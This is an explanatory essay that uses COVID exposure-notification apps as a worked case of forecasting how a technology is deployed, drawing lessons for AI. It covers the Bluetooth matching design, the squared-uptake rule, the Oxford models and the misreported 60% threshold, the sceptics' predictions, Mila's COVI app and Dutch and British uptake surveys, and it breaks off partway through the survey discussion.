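# What COVID exposure-notification apps show about forecasting the deployment of AI

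## How exposure-notification apps work and what a forecast of them had to get right

Exposure-notification apps are phone apps that warn people who have recently been near someone later found to be infected. Governments began releasing them in spring 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, hoping to speed up contact tracing, the long-standing practice of interviewing an infected person and then calling everyone that person remembers meeting. Exposure-notification apps are one kind of contact-tracing app. Others log visits to restaurants or pass data to health authorities.

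Before most of these apps existed, modellers forecast how far they would cut infections, and survey researchers forecast how many people would install them. According to *Characteristics Influencing Support for the National Health Service COVID-19 App*, uptake in many places fell below expectations, although earlier surveys had found strong public support. It also cites an estimate that the app used in England and Wales prevented roughly a million infections and saved about 10,000 lives in its first twelve months. The forecasts did not fail entirely, so it is worth finding out which parts were wrong and by how much.

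Forecasters of AI tools, like forecasters of the apps, have to work out from what a technology can do how many people will use it, how they will use it, and what will follow. The apps are a finished case, with dated forecasts, measured results, and few enough steps between them to check one by one. But they exchange Bluetooth codes and are not AI systems, so an error in forecasting them need not recur with AI.

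### One warning, step by step

Before anyone is ill, each phone with the app is already broadcasting short messages over Bluetooth Low Energy, a radio technology with a range of about 30 feet, and nearby phones with a compatible app store what they receive. GAO's *Exposure Notification* (2021), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, describes each message as a random code plus the strength at which the signal was sent. The code changes about every ten minutes, which makes it hard to track a phone's movements.

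The codes look random, but the phone computes them from a secret key that it renews each day. Troncoso, Bogdanov and colleagues developed this design, which Google and Apple then followed closely, and described it in *Deploying Decentralized, Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (2022). Anyone with a day's key can regenerate all the codes the phone sent that day. The phone therefore stores its keys, typically for 14 days, without sharing them unless its owner tests positive.

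When a user tests positive, the health authority gives her an authorisation code, which stops pranksters from setting off false warnings. If she agrees to share, her phone uploads the keys for the days when she could have infected others. The keys do not name her or anyone she met. Other phones regularly download the keys of everyone who has reported, use them to regenerate the codes those users' phones broadcast, and search their own logs for a match.

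A match means only that two phones were in range, so the phone then scores the risk. It roughly estimates how far apart the phones were from how much the signal weakened between them, and it gets the length of the contact from its log. GAO notes that the test generally follows the American definition of a close contact, at least 15 minutes within 6 feet over 24 hours, and that it doesn't account for masks or ventilation. Health agencies choose the score that triggers a warning and can change it, so the number of warnings per case depended partly on their decisions. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* records two reductions of the app's threshold in late 2020, both intended to notify more contacts.

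Finally, the phone shows a message advising the user to stay at home, watch for symptoms or take a test, and the user decides whether to follow that advice.

The apps were meant to warn people faster than human tracers could, and to reach contacts an infected person couldn't name, such as a stranger on the same train. Speed mattered because people can pass on the virus before they feel ill, so a warning that comes several days late may prevent very little transmission.

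### Why most countries ended on the Google-Apple system

The steps above describe a decentralised design, in which the phones do the matching and the server only passes on the keys of people who report. In a centralised design, the server issues the codes and can link each one to a user. A user who tests positive uploads the codes that her phone has *received*, and the server uses them to identify the people to warn. Singapore launched a centralised app in March 2020.

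GAO points out that a health authority can use central records to look for surges in cases or to find further exposures. The records can also be used for purposes that people did not agree to. Troncoso and colleagues note, for example, that Singapore's police gained access to the app's databases. Decentralised apps avoid that danger by keeping most of the information from the authority. The authority therefore does not learn who received a warning, which later made the apps' effects hard to measure.

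Several governments preferred a central server but could not make it work on iPhones. In June 2020, BBC's *UK virus-tracing app switches to Apple-Google model* reported that in British tests the government's own app registered about 75% of nearby Android phones but only 4% of iPhones, while the Google-Apple system logged 99% of both. The Google-Apple system was worse at judging distance, and in some tests it could not tell a phone in a pocket one metre away from a phone in a hand three metres away. The health secretary, Matt Hancock (2020), complained about both products in *Health and Social Care Secretary's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)*, but he had little choice except to switch. He said "our app won't work, because Apple won't change their system".

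Germany had reached the same point in April. South China Morning Post's *Germany flips to Apple-Google approach on smartphone contact tracing for coronavirus* reports that the government backed a centralised standard on a Friday and dropped it that Sunday. The standard needed Apple's cooperation, which Apple refused, according to Privacy International's *Germany pivots to decentralised contact tracing*. Italy and Denmark switched too, while France kept a central server. By 2022, more than 40 apps in Europe and the Americas ran on the Google-Apple system.

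Troncoso and colleagues, who had designed the winning approach, credit this outcome to both strong privacy protection and the support of the phone companies. In Britain and Germany, the phone companies' support seems to have been decisive.

Chen and Thio (2021), in *Exploring the Drivers and Barriers to Uptake for Digital Contact Tracing*, point out that Google and Apple barred governments from requiring people to use their system. The companies also required each user to switch it on. Masel, Petrie and colleagues (2023), in *Combatting SARS-CoV-2 With Digital Contact Tracing and Notification*, argue that the companies could have left it on by default and asked for consent only at the later steps. National uptake therefore depended partly on product decisions by two companies, which no survey of the public could have predicted.

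### The quantities a forecast needs

Masel and colleagues list six things that must all go right for a warning to stop an infection from spreading further. The infected person must have the app, and so must the contact. The app must judge the encounter risky. The infected person must be diagnosed promptly, and the warnings must go out quickly after that. The contact must then change behaviour in time. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the app stops 26% of transmission (0.8⁶). At 40% per step, it stops 0.4%. Because the rates multiply, modest optimism about each step produces a large error in the forecast. A forecaster who expects 80% at every step, when the true rate is 60%, predicts a 26% reduction instead of about 5%.

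For forecasting, it helps to express these conditions as measurable quantities. *Uptake* is the share of a stated population that has or uses the app. *Detection* is the share of risky encounters between users that the phones register. *Reporting* is the share of infected users who get a positive test and then share their keys. *Speed* is how quickly the warning arrives, and *adherence* is how fully people who receive a warning follow it. The last quantity is the number of infections prevented per person who complies. It is small even when everything works, because most people who receive a warning never caught the virus, so their staying at home prevents no infections.

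A rough forecast multiplies these together:

infections prevented = users who report × warnings per report × adherence × infections prevented per person who complies

In an invented example, if 1,000 users report, each report produces 3 warnings, half the recipients comply and each person who complies prevents 0.05 infections on average, the app prevents 75 infections. The number of warnings per report depends partly on how well the app detects contacts, and the number of infections each person prevents depends partly on how quickly the warning arrives. Halving uptake halves both the number of users who report and the number of people each report reaches, so the total falls to about 19.

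Modellers more often state the result as a change in the *reproduction number*, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1, so the effect of a given percentage cut depends on where R starts. A 27% cut lowers R from 1.3 to 0.95, which ends the growth, but it lowers an R of 2.7 only to about 2.0, so the epidemic keeps growing.

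Uptake is harder to measure than it sounds. Chen and Thio ask whether the population should include children, or adults without smartphones, and they warn that most countries published only downloads, which can exceed the number of people using the app. For example, Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues (2021), in *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing*, report that 28% of adults in Norway installed the country's first app, but the contact records that they analysed, covering 18 days, came from the phones of 12.5% of adults. Masel and colleagues observe that what matters is uptake among people likely to become infected, who were essential workers during lockdowns and disproportionately young adults once staying at home became optional.

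### Why uptake matters twice

An exposure-notification app can warn someone about an encounter only if both people have the app. If users are spread at random through the population, each person's chance of having it equals uptake, so the share of encounters the app can cover is uptake squared. At 60% uptake, the level that became famous in 2020, the app can cover 36% of encounters. At 28% it can cover about 8%, so reducing uptake by roughly half reduces coverage by more than three quarters.

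Missed detections reduce coverage further. Elmokashfi and colleagues estimated that the Norwegian app detected about 80% of encounters between users, so with 60% uptake it would catch roughly 30% of contacts instead of 36%.

The effect on R follows a similar curve. Burgio, Steinegger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of homophily on digital proximity tracing*, derived a formula for it in a deliberately generous model, where a user infected by another user passes the virus to nobody. With uptake *u* and an initial reproduction number R₀,

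R = (R₀/2) × [1 − αu + √((1 − αu)² + 4α²u(1 − u))]

The term α measures how much app users mix with non-users. It is 1 when people mix at random and 0 when users meet only other users. The table applies the rule and the formula assuming random mixing (α = 1).

| Uptake | Encounters where both people have the app | Encounters caught at 80% detection | Fall in R with a perfect app |
|---|---|---|---|
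| 20% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| 28% | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| 40% | 16% | 13% | 13% |
| 60% | 36% | 29% | 27% |
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 49% |

R falls by less than the share of encounters the app covers. Users who receive a warning stop spreading the virus, so the people still spreading it are less likely than the general population to use the app.

People resemble their friends, relatives and colleagues in age, income and habits, so app users tend to cluster together. Burgio and colleagues cite Swiss data in which about 70% of users' contacts also had the app, when 20% of the country did. The app therefore covered 20% × 70%, or 14%, of encounters, compared with 4% under the squared rule, which assumes that people mix at random.

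With the Swiss figures in the formula (α = 0.375), clustering more than triples coverage but increases a perfect app's effect on R by only half, from a 3.4% cut under random mixing to about 5%. Clustering brings more users together, where the app protects them, but it also leaves non-users among themselves, where the virus spreads as before. If users and non-users never mix, R does not fall at all. Once uptake passes two thirds, any clustering leaves R higher than it would be under random mixing. At 80% uptake, a perfect app cuts R by 49% under random mixing but by only 34% when α is 0.5.

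Clustering can affect the total number of people infected differently from R, and the models' results differ somewhat. In one of Burgio and colleagues' examples, with 30% uptake and an R₀ of 1.5, more clustering always meant fewer infections. Rizi, Faqeeh and colleagues (2021), in *Epidemic Spreading and Digital Contact Tracing*, found that clustering helped only up to a point short of complete separation, and that outbreaks grew whenever users mixed mainly with non-users. A simulation by Burdinski, Brockmann and Maier (2022), in *Understanding the impact of digital contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic*, also gave better results when participation was highly clustered. The squared rule is therefore probably somewhat too pessimistic at the 20% to 40% uptake that Burgio and colleagues regard as typical, but it remains a much better guide than assuming that half the uptake brings half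 the benefit.

### Conditional forecasts, unconditional forecasts and calibration

A *conditional forecast* predicts an effect on the assumption that something else happens. *Quality and Adoption of COVID-19 Tracing Apps and Recommendations for Development* summarises work by Hinch and colleagues, who found that the epidemic could be suppressed if 80% of smartphone users, or 56% of the British population, used an app. They did not predict that this many people would use one. If only half as many did and the epidemic continued, that would not refute their finding, because its condition was not met.

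An *unconditional forecast* is a prediction that makes no such assumption, such as "30% of adults will be using the app by December." Surveys came closer to this kind of forecast. Jonker, de Bekker-Grob and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps*, asked 900 Dutch respondents to choose between described apps and used the answers to predict uptake itself. Their prediction still varied with the app's design, so it became unconditional only once the government had chosen a design.

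Policymakers need an unconditional forecast, which means weighting each conditional forecast by the probability of its condition. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 had given 60% uptake a 20% chance and 28% uptake an 80% chance. Using the table, the forecaster would have expected R to fall by between 10% and 11%, much less than the 27% expected at 60% uptake.

*Calibration* has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Strictly, it is the match between stated probabilities and how often events occur. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of ten countries reaching some level of uptake, and seven reach it, those forecasts are well calibrated. Checking this takes many forecasts with probabilities attached. In the looser sense, calibrating means using past errors to correct new forecasts: if earlier surveys predicted twice the uptake that followed, one halves the next survey's figure. (Epidemiologists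 also "calibrate" a model when they fit it to recorded data, as in *Modeling the effect of exposure notification and non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission*, a study of Washington State.)

The looser kind of correction works only on the quantity that was misforecast. If past uptake forecasts were double the actual uptake, it is reasonable to halve a new uptake forecast, but it is a mistake to halve the forecast of infections prevented, because under random mixing half the uptake leaves about a quarter of the coverage.

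## March to September 2020: forecasts of how far apps would cut infections

Christophe Fraser's group at Oxford University made much of the early case for exposure-notification apps, and its models supported the British app project and several others in Europe. The group's forecasts depended on enough people using an app and following its warnings. Critics writing in the same weeks mostly doubted that enough people would, so the two sides disagreed less about epidemiology than it seems from their language.

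### Why the warnings had to be fast

In March 2020, Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues studied 40 pairs of people in which one had very probably infected the other (*Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing*). They estimated from the dates when these people fell ill that an infected person passes on the virus, on average, about 5.0 days after catching it. Symptoms take about 5.5 days to appear, so many people infect others before they know they are ill.

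The researchers then modelled how infectious a person is on each day after infection, using data from the early epidemic in China, where cases had doubled every five days. Their central estimate of R₀ was 2.0, which they divided among four routes of transmission.

| Route | New infections per case | Share of R₀ |
|---|---|---|
| From people who do not yet have symptoms | 0.9 | 47% |
| From people with symptoms | 0.8 | 38% |
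| From contaminated surroundings | 0.2 | 10% |
| From people who never develop symptoms | 0.1 | 6% |

These figures are rough. The 10% for contaminated surroundings is an assumption based on anecdote, and the uncertainty range for infections before symptoms runs from 0.2 to 1.1 per case. But the argument depends on only one result from the table, which is that R would still be about 1.2, and the epidemic would keep growing, even if everyone with symptoms isolated perfectly from the moment they felt ill. Some people therefore have to isolate before they feel ill, and the way to find them is through their recent contacts.

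Human tracers could find those people, but Ferretti and colleagues argued that they would usually be too late. An app removes the delay between confirming a case and warning the contacts. The delay between first symptoms and diagnosis remains, and in the model the epidemic can no longer be controlled if that delay is long enough.

Ferretti and colleagues also wrote down how successful app-based tracing would be:

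tracing success = uptake² × share of infectious contacts detected × fall in infectiousness among people warned

With 60% uptake, 80% detection and a 90% fall in infectiousness, tracing success is about 26%. Raising it to 50% would take 83% uptake.

The paper was less hopeful about Europe than its title suggests. Cases were growing faster there than in China. If a higher R₀ was the cause, the paper said, control by tracing and isolation alone would require "near-universal app usage and near-perfect compliance". But it also said the model might understate an app's effect, because it left out the further tracing that starts when a warned contact becomes a confirmed case.

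### A model city of one million people

On 16 April, in a report to NHSX, the health service's technology unit, the same group estimated how many users would be enough for Britain. The report, *Effective Configurations of a Digital Contact Tracing App* (Hinch, Probert and colleagues, 2020), simulated a city of one million people. Each person lives in a household, goes to a workplace, school or regular social group, and meets strangers at random, for example on public transport. To match the faster growth in Europe, the researchers assumed that cases doubled every 3 to 3.5 days, which put R₀ at 3.0 to 3.4. The city goes through a 35-day lockdown and then returns to normal social life with the app running.

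The main assumptions were these:

- Users report their own symptoms, and the app warns their contacts at once, without waiting for a test.
- The app registers 80% of contacts between users.
- Everyone who receives a warning begins a 14-day quarantine, and 2% of those in quarantine give up each day. About three quarters therefore last the full two weeks.
- 80% of people with symptoms isolate with their households, whether or not they have the app.
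- People over 70 stay at home throughout, and children under 10 do not use the app.

With these assumptions, 56% uptake was enough to suppress the epidemic: 80% of smartphone owners, who made up about 70% of the population.

The result also depended on whom the app sent into quarantine. Warning only direct contacts kept the epidemic down when it grew more slowly, but not when it grew faster. Quarantining the contacts' households as well worked at every growth rate Hinch and colleagues tried, but it confined the largest number of uninfected people. They assumed that between 0.05% and 0.5% of users would report symptoms each day for reasons unrelated to COVID-19. At 0.2%, with 56% uptake in a country of 65 million, that means more than 70,000 mistaken reports a day. At that rate, the number of people in quarantine with the app was still half the number under lockdown.

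Testing people after they reported symptoms, and releasing their contacts if the test was negative, reduced quarantine the most in the forecast. Waiting for a positive test before warning anyone led to more infections and deaths, even if results came within 24 hours. The Google-Apple apps generally waited for a positive test, so the 56% forecast described a faster app than most countries got. Even 56% uptake would therefore not have shown whether the forecast was right.

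In this simulation, deaths over 140 days fell roughly in a straight line as uptake rose, so half the uptake would still prevent about half as many deaths. The share of contacts covered rises with the square of uptake, but Hinch and colleagues explain that the curved relation between R and the size of the epidemic roughly cancelled this effect. A forecaster who applies the squared rule directly to deaths can therefore be too pessimistic.

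Oxford University's *Digital contact tracing can slow or even stop coronavirus transmission* (2020), the press release for the report, added a forecast that the app would avert one infection for every one to two users. At 56% uptake, that would be 18 to 36 million infections in Britain. A number that large is possible only if the epidemic would otherwise be almost uncontrolled. In practice, governments brought back restrictions when cases rose, which left far fewer infections for an app to prevent. If the app averted far fewer infections per user than forecast, that alone would not show that it had detected fewer contacts or that users had ignored it.

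Britain's scientific advisers received a sceptical review of the work at the end of April. The reviewers, Ackland and Ackland (2020), found no technical errors but thought the assumed compliance was optimistic without enforcement. They estimated that people who received a warning would typically have about a 5% chance of being infected, so the average user would quarantine unnecessarily 20 times before catching the virus. They also questioned the claim that the app saved lives. In most scenarios infections were still rising where the graphs ended, so the app might only have postponed them.

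The reviewers concluded that success required about 75% uptake, detection of at least 85% of infectious contacts, and 80% of warned users quarantining before they had symptoms. On Android phones, 75% uptake would have made the app more popular than Facebook. The reviewers took this as a reason to doubt that uptake would get that high, which moved them from a conditional forecast towards an unconditional one.

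*Digital proximity tracing on empirical contact networks for pandemic control* used recorded human contacts instead of a synthetic city. It found that apps could help control new outbreaks if masks and distancing had already lowered R, infected people isolated quickly and compliance was high. It found no benefit in tracing the contacts of contacts. This seems to conflict with the finding by Hinch and colleagues that quarantine had to extend to contacts' households when the epidemic grew fast, although households are a much narrower group than all contacts of contacts.

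### How 56% became "apps need 60% to work"

In the April press release, Fraser said that the group's models showed "we can stop the epidemic if approximately 60% of the population" used the app, and added in the same sentence that fewer users would still reduce cases and deaths. Further down, the release gave the more exact figure of 56%, which assumed shielding of the over-70s, and said that users had to follow the app's recommendations.

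Most of this was lost as the 60% figure spread. AlgorithmWatch's *Digital contact tracing apps* describes a story, popular in the mainstream media for months, that only apps downloaded by 60% of the population would be effective. The story changed "stop the epidemic" to "be effective" and referred to downloads instead of use. It also left out the second half of Fraser's sentence.

*Contact tracing apps and solutionism* (2020) gives a milder version, that no country came near the 60% needed to make an app "a stand-alone solution". This is closer to the simulation, in which the app had to hold down the epidemic without general social distancing, but it leaves out that older people were also shielded and people with symptoms isolated. It also credits the figure to Ferretti and colleagues. Their paper supplied the formula for tracing success, but the threshold came from the later simulation.

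The Oxford group's spokeswoman, Andrea Stewart, tried to correct the record, telling *MIT Technology Review* that there had been a lot of misreporting and that the app had a protective effect at "much lower levels" of use. LF Public Health (2020), a Linux Foundation project that was helping health agencies launch apps, repeats her comments. An accompanying chart showed fewer cases when 14%, 28%, 42% or 56% of the whole population used the app. Those levels correspond to 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of smartphone owners, so here too the uptake figure depends on which population is counted.

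The correction is right, but journalists did not invent the threshold. Hinch and colleagues had written that low use of the app would lead to a resurgence and further lockdowns. In effect, they forecast that an app with about 56% uptake could stop the epidemic under the stated conditions, and that an app with fewer users would prevent some infections and delay the next lockdown. Results from a country with 28% uptake can test only the second forecast. Anyone who judges that country's app against the 60% figure will record a failure whatever the app achieved.

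### Fifteen per cent uptake in Washington State

By September 2020 the Oxford group was modelling uptake that health agencies might realistically expect. In *Modeling the effect of exposure notification and non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission*, Matthew Abueg of Google Research and colleagues at Google and Oxford adapted the model city to Washington State's three largest counties. Google had built half of the system whose benefits they were estimating, which is a reason to look closely at their assumptions.

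The researchers matched their simulated populations to local data on households and jobs, and fitted the model to recorded deaths and data on people's movements up to 11 July 2020. Then they ran it forward to 25 December, with and without an app. This time warnings went out only after a positive test or a hospital diagnosis, and test results came two days after symptoms began. The app again registered 80% of risky contacts between users. Of the users it warned, 90% started quarantine, and 2% of those dropped out each day.

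The forecast for 15% uptake was about 8% fewer infections and 6% fewer deaths. In simulations of 30%, 45%, 60% and 75% uptake, infections fell further as uptake rose. The table gives the forecast reductions for the lowest and highest uptake.

| County | Infections, 15% uptake | Deaths, 15% uptake | Infections, 75% uptake | Deaths, 75% uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King | 3.9–5.8% | 2.2–6.6% | 56–73% | 52–70% |
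| Pierce | 8.1–9.6% | 11.2–11.3% | 73–79% | 69–78% |
| Snohomish | 6.3–11.8% | 8.2–15.0% | 67–81% | 63–78% |

The headline 6% for deaths is below the entire range for both Pierce and Snohomish counties, so the county figures are better to check. In the forecasts, five times the uptake prevented roughly 8 to 13 times as many infections. That is more than a proportional increase, but well below the 25 times that the squared rule gives for contacts.

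With 15% uptake and random mixing, only about 2% of encounters would be between two app users. The forecast reduction in infections can be larger, at 8%, because it covers all infections over five and a half months, and preventing one infection in July also prevents those that would have followed from it by December. If an app reduces the number of people each infected person infects by just 1.5%, the tenth round of infections is 14% smaller than it would have been without the app.

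Abueg and colleagues also estimated that, with human contact tracing at the recommended level of 15 tracers per 100,000 people, an app with 22% to 37% uptake would offset the extra infections from a 10% to 20% reopening of normal social contact. Fraser said in Oxford University's *New research shows tracing apps can save lives at all levels* that well-staffed human tracing and an app with 15% uptake could together reduce infections by 15% and deaths by 11%.

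This forecast was also misreported. The Next Web's *Why contact-tracing apps haven't lived up to expectations* (2020) gives reductions of 4% to 12% in infections and 2% to 15% in deaths for human tracing and the app combined, but those ranges match the county figures for the app alone. Readers who had heard in spring that apps were useless below 60% adoption now saw a forecast for 15% adoption, but one that understated the app's own contribution.

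The Washington forecast's general claim, about how much a given level of uptake reduces infections, can still be checked, although its exact scenario cannot. The simulated app starts on 11 July, but Abueg and colleagues posted the paper on 2 September, and they called their results "an exploration of possible outcomes, not a prediction". The forecast works out at about half a per cent fewer infections for each percentage point of uptake. Fraser, Kendall and colleagues, in *Epidemiology of the NHS COVID-19 contact tracing app*, later expressed the effect of the app in England and Wales in the same unit. Elder, Arrouzet and colleagues (2024) assessed Washington's own system in *Evaluation of the effectiveness of Washington State’s digital COVID-19 exposure notification system*.

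### What the sceptics expected

The modellers varied uptake and mostly took adherence as given. Several well-known critics, some from computer security, started by considering how people would behave once they had installed the app.

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, was one of the people the health service was consulting about its app. In *Contact Tracing in the Real World*, posted on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper on 12 April 2020, he predicted that privacy and economics together would make the app fail, and he suspected that the whole effort was "do-something-itis". He argued that only tinkerers and people who do whatever the government asks have an incentive to use a voluntary app. If uptake stayed at 10% to 15%, as in Singapore at the time, he expected that the app would not be "much use" and that countries would have to hire more human tracers.

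Uptake is easier to check than "not much use", because Anderson attached no number to the latter. At 15% uptake, Abueg and colleagues forecast 8% fewer infections, and Anderson could have accepted that figure and still called the app not much use. They would then disagree about whether an 8% reduction was worth the effort, which no measurement of the app can settle.

The technology researcher Ashkan Soltani, the law professor Ryan Calo and the biologist Carl Bergstrom raised the same incentive problem in Brookings' *Contact-tracing apps are not a solution to the COVID-19 crisis*. A warning mainly protects other people, while the person who receives it misses work and stays away from friends. They thought apps might help "on the margins" by directing tests to people at higher risk, but considered anything beyond that implausible at best.

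Soltani, Calo and Bergstrom's most useful prediction was that many people would start to disregard the warnings after one or two unnecessary quarantines. They noted that people have about a dozen close contacts a day, but an infected person infects only two or three others over the whole illness. If someone is infectious for five days and meets different people each day, that is 60 contacts, of whom about 4% catch the virus. This is close to the 5% that Ackland and Ackland derived from the Oxford simulations.

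Anderson expected the same and gave examples. He had recently chatted to a neighbour outdoors, about three metres apart in a crosswind, and thought an app would have recorded a risky contact. Bluetooth also passes through plasterboard, so students could receive warnings about people in the next room. He wrote that people who get large numbers of such alarms learn to click them away.

Hinch and colleagues assumed that everyone who received a warning would begin quarantine, and Abueg and colleagues assumed that 90% would. Neither model reduced that share as false alarms accumulated, although critics assumed it would fall. Researchers could in principle test this by comparing people's responses to their first warning and to later ones, but with decentralised apps the evidence would have to come mainly from surveys.

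In *Me on COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps*, posted on 1 May, Bruce Schneier (2020), a security expert at Harvard, repeated his view that the apps had "absolutely no value". He argued that a warning was too unreliable to justify two weeks of quarantine, and that without cheap, fast and accurate tests the recipient could not find out whether she was infected. He added that someone who received no warning could not conclude that she was safe. He predicted that people would share their bad experiences on social media and that the loss of trust would be worse than having no app.

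Readers replied under the post that Schneier was judging the app as a diagnosis for one person, when its purpose was to slow an epidemic. One pointed out that transmission would fall if even one in five or six of the relevant recipients isolated when they otherwise would not have, and that a small fall matters when R is near 1. Another noted that human tracing works even though it also quarantines many uninfected people and misses many infected ones. The logic of these replies seems right, but they leave open whether enough people would act on a warning from a phone, and Schneier's case is stronger on that point.

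"Absolutely no value" is nevertheless the easiest of the sceptics' claims to refute, since any reliably measured fall in infections contradicts it. His prediction about trust is much harder to test, because he gave no date or amount and trust in an app can fall for reasons other than false alarms.

The critics also pointed to encounters that no app could record. Soltani, Calo and Bergstrom calculated that with smartphone ownership at 81% in the United States, an app on every smartphone would cover at most 65% of exposures. This figure follows from the squared rule, so the modellers would have agreed with it. In *The Fallibility of Contact-Tracing Apps* (2020), Sapiezynski, Pruessing and Sekara objected more generally that proposals assumed people had internet access and smartphones and were willing and able to install an app. Hinch and colleagues had allowed for smartphone ownership by age,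 but they varied people's willingness to install an app without forecasting it.

Some predictions were never tested under the conditions they assumed. Anderson imagined a schoolboy reporting symptoms to get his whole school sent home, and pranksters tying a phone to a dog. Soltani, Calo and Bergstrom feared that a political operative could lower turnout by faking an outbreak. These attacks are easy if users can report their own symptoms, as in the main Oxford scenarios. Authorisation codes largely prevented such reports, so finding that attacks were rare would not show that the critics were wrong about the original design. The codes also made users wait for a test, which gave up some of the speed on which the Oxford argument depended.

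Jason Bay, the official behind Singapore's TraceTogether app, had more experience of a working system than any other critic. *Tech isn't solution to COVID-19, says Singapore director of contact tracing app* (Ng) reports that in April 2020 he said "without qualification" that no Bluetooth system, existing or planned, was ready to replace human tracers. About one in six people in Singapore had installed TraceTogether by then.

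Bay's reason was that an app applies one rule to every encounter, while a human tracer can take the setting into account. He cited a choir in Washington State in which 45 members caught the virus. An app that looked for contacts within two metres would have missed those infections, but a tracer could have widened the search after learning that the group had been singing. The same rule could produce a false alarm when two people stood on opposite sides of a window. He also thought frightened people needed someone to explain what had happened and what to do next.

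Bay's claim was about what was ready in April 2020, but it implies a testable forecast that countries would still need human tracers after launching an app. The Oxford group did not dispute this. Hinch and colleagues wrote that app-based tracing should not be separate from testing, distancing and other public health measures, and that conventional tracing could enhance it. Bay was arguing against the hope that software could replace tracers. Some politicians and companies may have held that hope, but the Oxford models did not support it.

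Elmokashfi and colleagues later measured an 80% detection rate in Norway, the same figure the Oxford group had assumed. If the critics meant that phones would miss most contacts, their doubts about Bluetooth were too strong. The measurement does not address the objection about false alarms, since an app can detect nearly every nearby phone and still warn people who were never at risk.

### COVI, a machine-learning forecast that nobody could test

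The apps in these forecasts used fixed rules. Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, proposed an app that would have used machine learning to estimate each user's risk of infection on a graded scale. The *COVI White Paper* (2020), co-written by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, describes how the app would have combined users' medical conditions and reported symptoms with how long and how close their encounters were, and with the estimated risk of the people they met. Several moderately risky encounters could then have raised a user's own estimated risk, in principle before any of the people they met had tested positive.

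Mila's researchers expected this to overcome some of the limits of ordinary app-based tracing. If it worked, the app could have warned people earlier than one that waits for a test, and more precisely than one that uses a fixed threshold. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), which published a critical response to the proposal, Mila also claimed that the app would help people make informed decisions about their movements and give public health policy a better basis in data.

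The app needed user data before it had any. *Machine learning applications for COVID-19* (2021) explains that the developers first trained the models on simulated epidemics and planned to adjust the simulator once the app collected real data. To see what the models might achieve, they ran them inside the simulator and let the risk estimates influence how the simulated people behaved. Whether a good result there would hold in practice depends on how closely real people and infections resemble the simulated ones.

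An addendum to the COVI white paper, dated 14 July 2020, reported that the Canadian government had declined to endorse COVI and would promote another decentralised app. COVI's developers decided not to release it to the public, to avoid splitting users between competing apps. The real data was therefore never collected, and there is no evidence on whether machine learning would have improved COVI's warnings in practice. A forecaster in May 2020 would have needed to estimate the chance that the government would adopt the app at all, which the simulator could not do.

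## April 2020 to 2021: how many people were expected to install, and how many did

Epidemic modellers could assume an uptake of 15% or 75% and calculate the effects, but survey researchers tried to predict uptake itself. Most ran their surveys in spring 2020, before their countries had an app, and many of their forecasts fell between 50% and 75%. Montagni, Roussel and colleagues (2021), in *Health Care Students’ Knowledge of and Attitudes, Beliefs, and Practices*, put downloads by October 2020 at 4% of the population in France, 21% in Germany and 27% in England and Wales. Part of the gap between the forecasts and these figures is real error, and part arises because the surveys measured the share of adults willing to install an app, while the download figures are divided by the whole population.

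### From repeated choices to an adoption rate

In mid-April 2020, Jonker and colleagues ran a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between versions of a product and researchers work out from the choices how much they value each feature. The 900 Dutch respondents each made 14 choices, picking one of two imaginary apps or neither. The apps differed in how large a gathering their users could attend, how detailed the warning was, who received it, whether everyone warned could get a test, who entered a positive result, and how much users were paid each month (€0, €5 or €10).

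The researchers then estimated a score for each feature. An app's total score, V, is the sum of its features' scores, and having no app gets a score as well. The probability that a person installs the app is

P(install) = e^V(app) / (e^V(app) + e^V(no app))

Of the 900 respondents, 226 picked neither app all 14 times, and Jonker and colleagues set their probability of installing one at zero. For the average person among the other 674, having no app scored −3.44 and the app the researchers considered most realistic scored 0.45, which makes installation 98% likely. But people varied widely around that average, so the researchers calculated each person's probability and took the mean, which was about 86% for the 674 and 64.1% for the whole sample.

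The app's features made little difference to the forecast, because just over half the respondents picked an app every time, whatever it offered. The forecast was 59.3% for the least attractive app and 65.7% for the most attractive.

The same questionnaire also asked people whether they would use an app if one became available. Only 43.1% agreed, 27.8% disagreed, and the rest were neutral. Even among the 460 people who had picked an app in every choice, a third did not agree that they would use one. The choice task had no neutral answer, so someone who only slightly preferred having an app could pick one all 14 times, and the formula would then rate them as nearly certain to install it. Excluding neutral answers, 61% of respondents to the direct question agreed, which is close to the 64.1% from the choice task. The experiment seems to have counted most of the undecided respondents as users.

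The description of the app probably raised the forecast too. Respondents had to assume that it met European privacy and security rules, although all seven candidate apps the Dutch government tested that month had privacy and security problems. The "most realistic" app also let users attend gatherings of up to 30 people, but the authorities had said they would not use the app to control access to public places.

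In a second Dutch experiment, predicted uptake depended heavily on what respondents were told about the app. For *Societal Effects Are a Major Factor*, Mouter, Collewet and colleagues (2021) surveyed 926 adults in late May 2020. They told respondents how many deaths each app would prevent if most of the country installed it, from 1,000 to 10,000, and how many households it would spare from long-term financial trouble. Predicted uptake was 24% with the worst of these effects and 78% with the best. The researchers point out that this is circular, because uptake depends on how many deaths the app prevents, which in turn depends on uptake. An accurate description of the app would therefore have required already knowing the uptake that the experiment was meant to predict.

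The Dutch government wanted 60% of the population to use its app, a target it took from modelling studies. Jonker and colleagues concluded that an app with realistic features could exceed that target, but answers to the direct question in their survey gave much less reason for confidence.

### Forecasts for Britain and Germany

Wiertz, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Predicted Adoption Rates of Contact Tracing App Configurations*, published a similar experiment with 2,061 people in the United Kingdom on 28 April. They predicted 51.1% uptake for the app that the government seemed to be building and 73.5% for a version that they recommended. Most of the difference came from having the National Health Service (NHS) run the app instead of the government and giving users who were isolating priority for a test. Predicted uptake for an intrusive app nicknamed "Big Brother" was 54.6%, slightly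 higher than for the expected app, because respondents valued the testing it offered.

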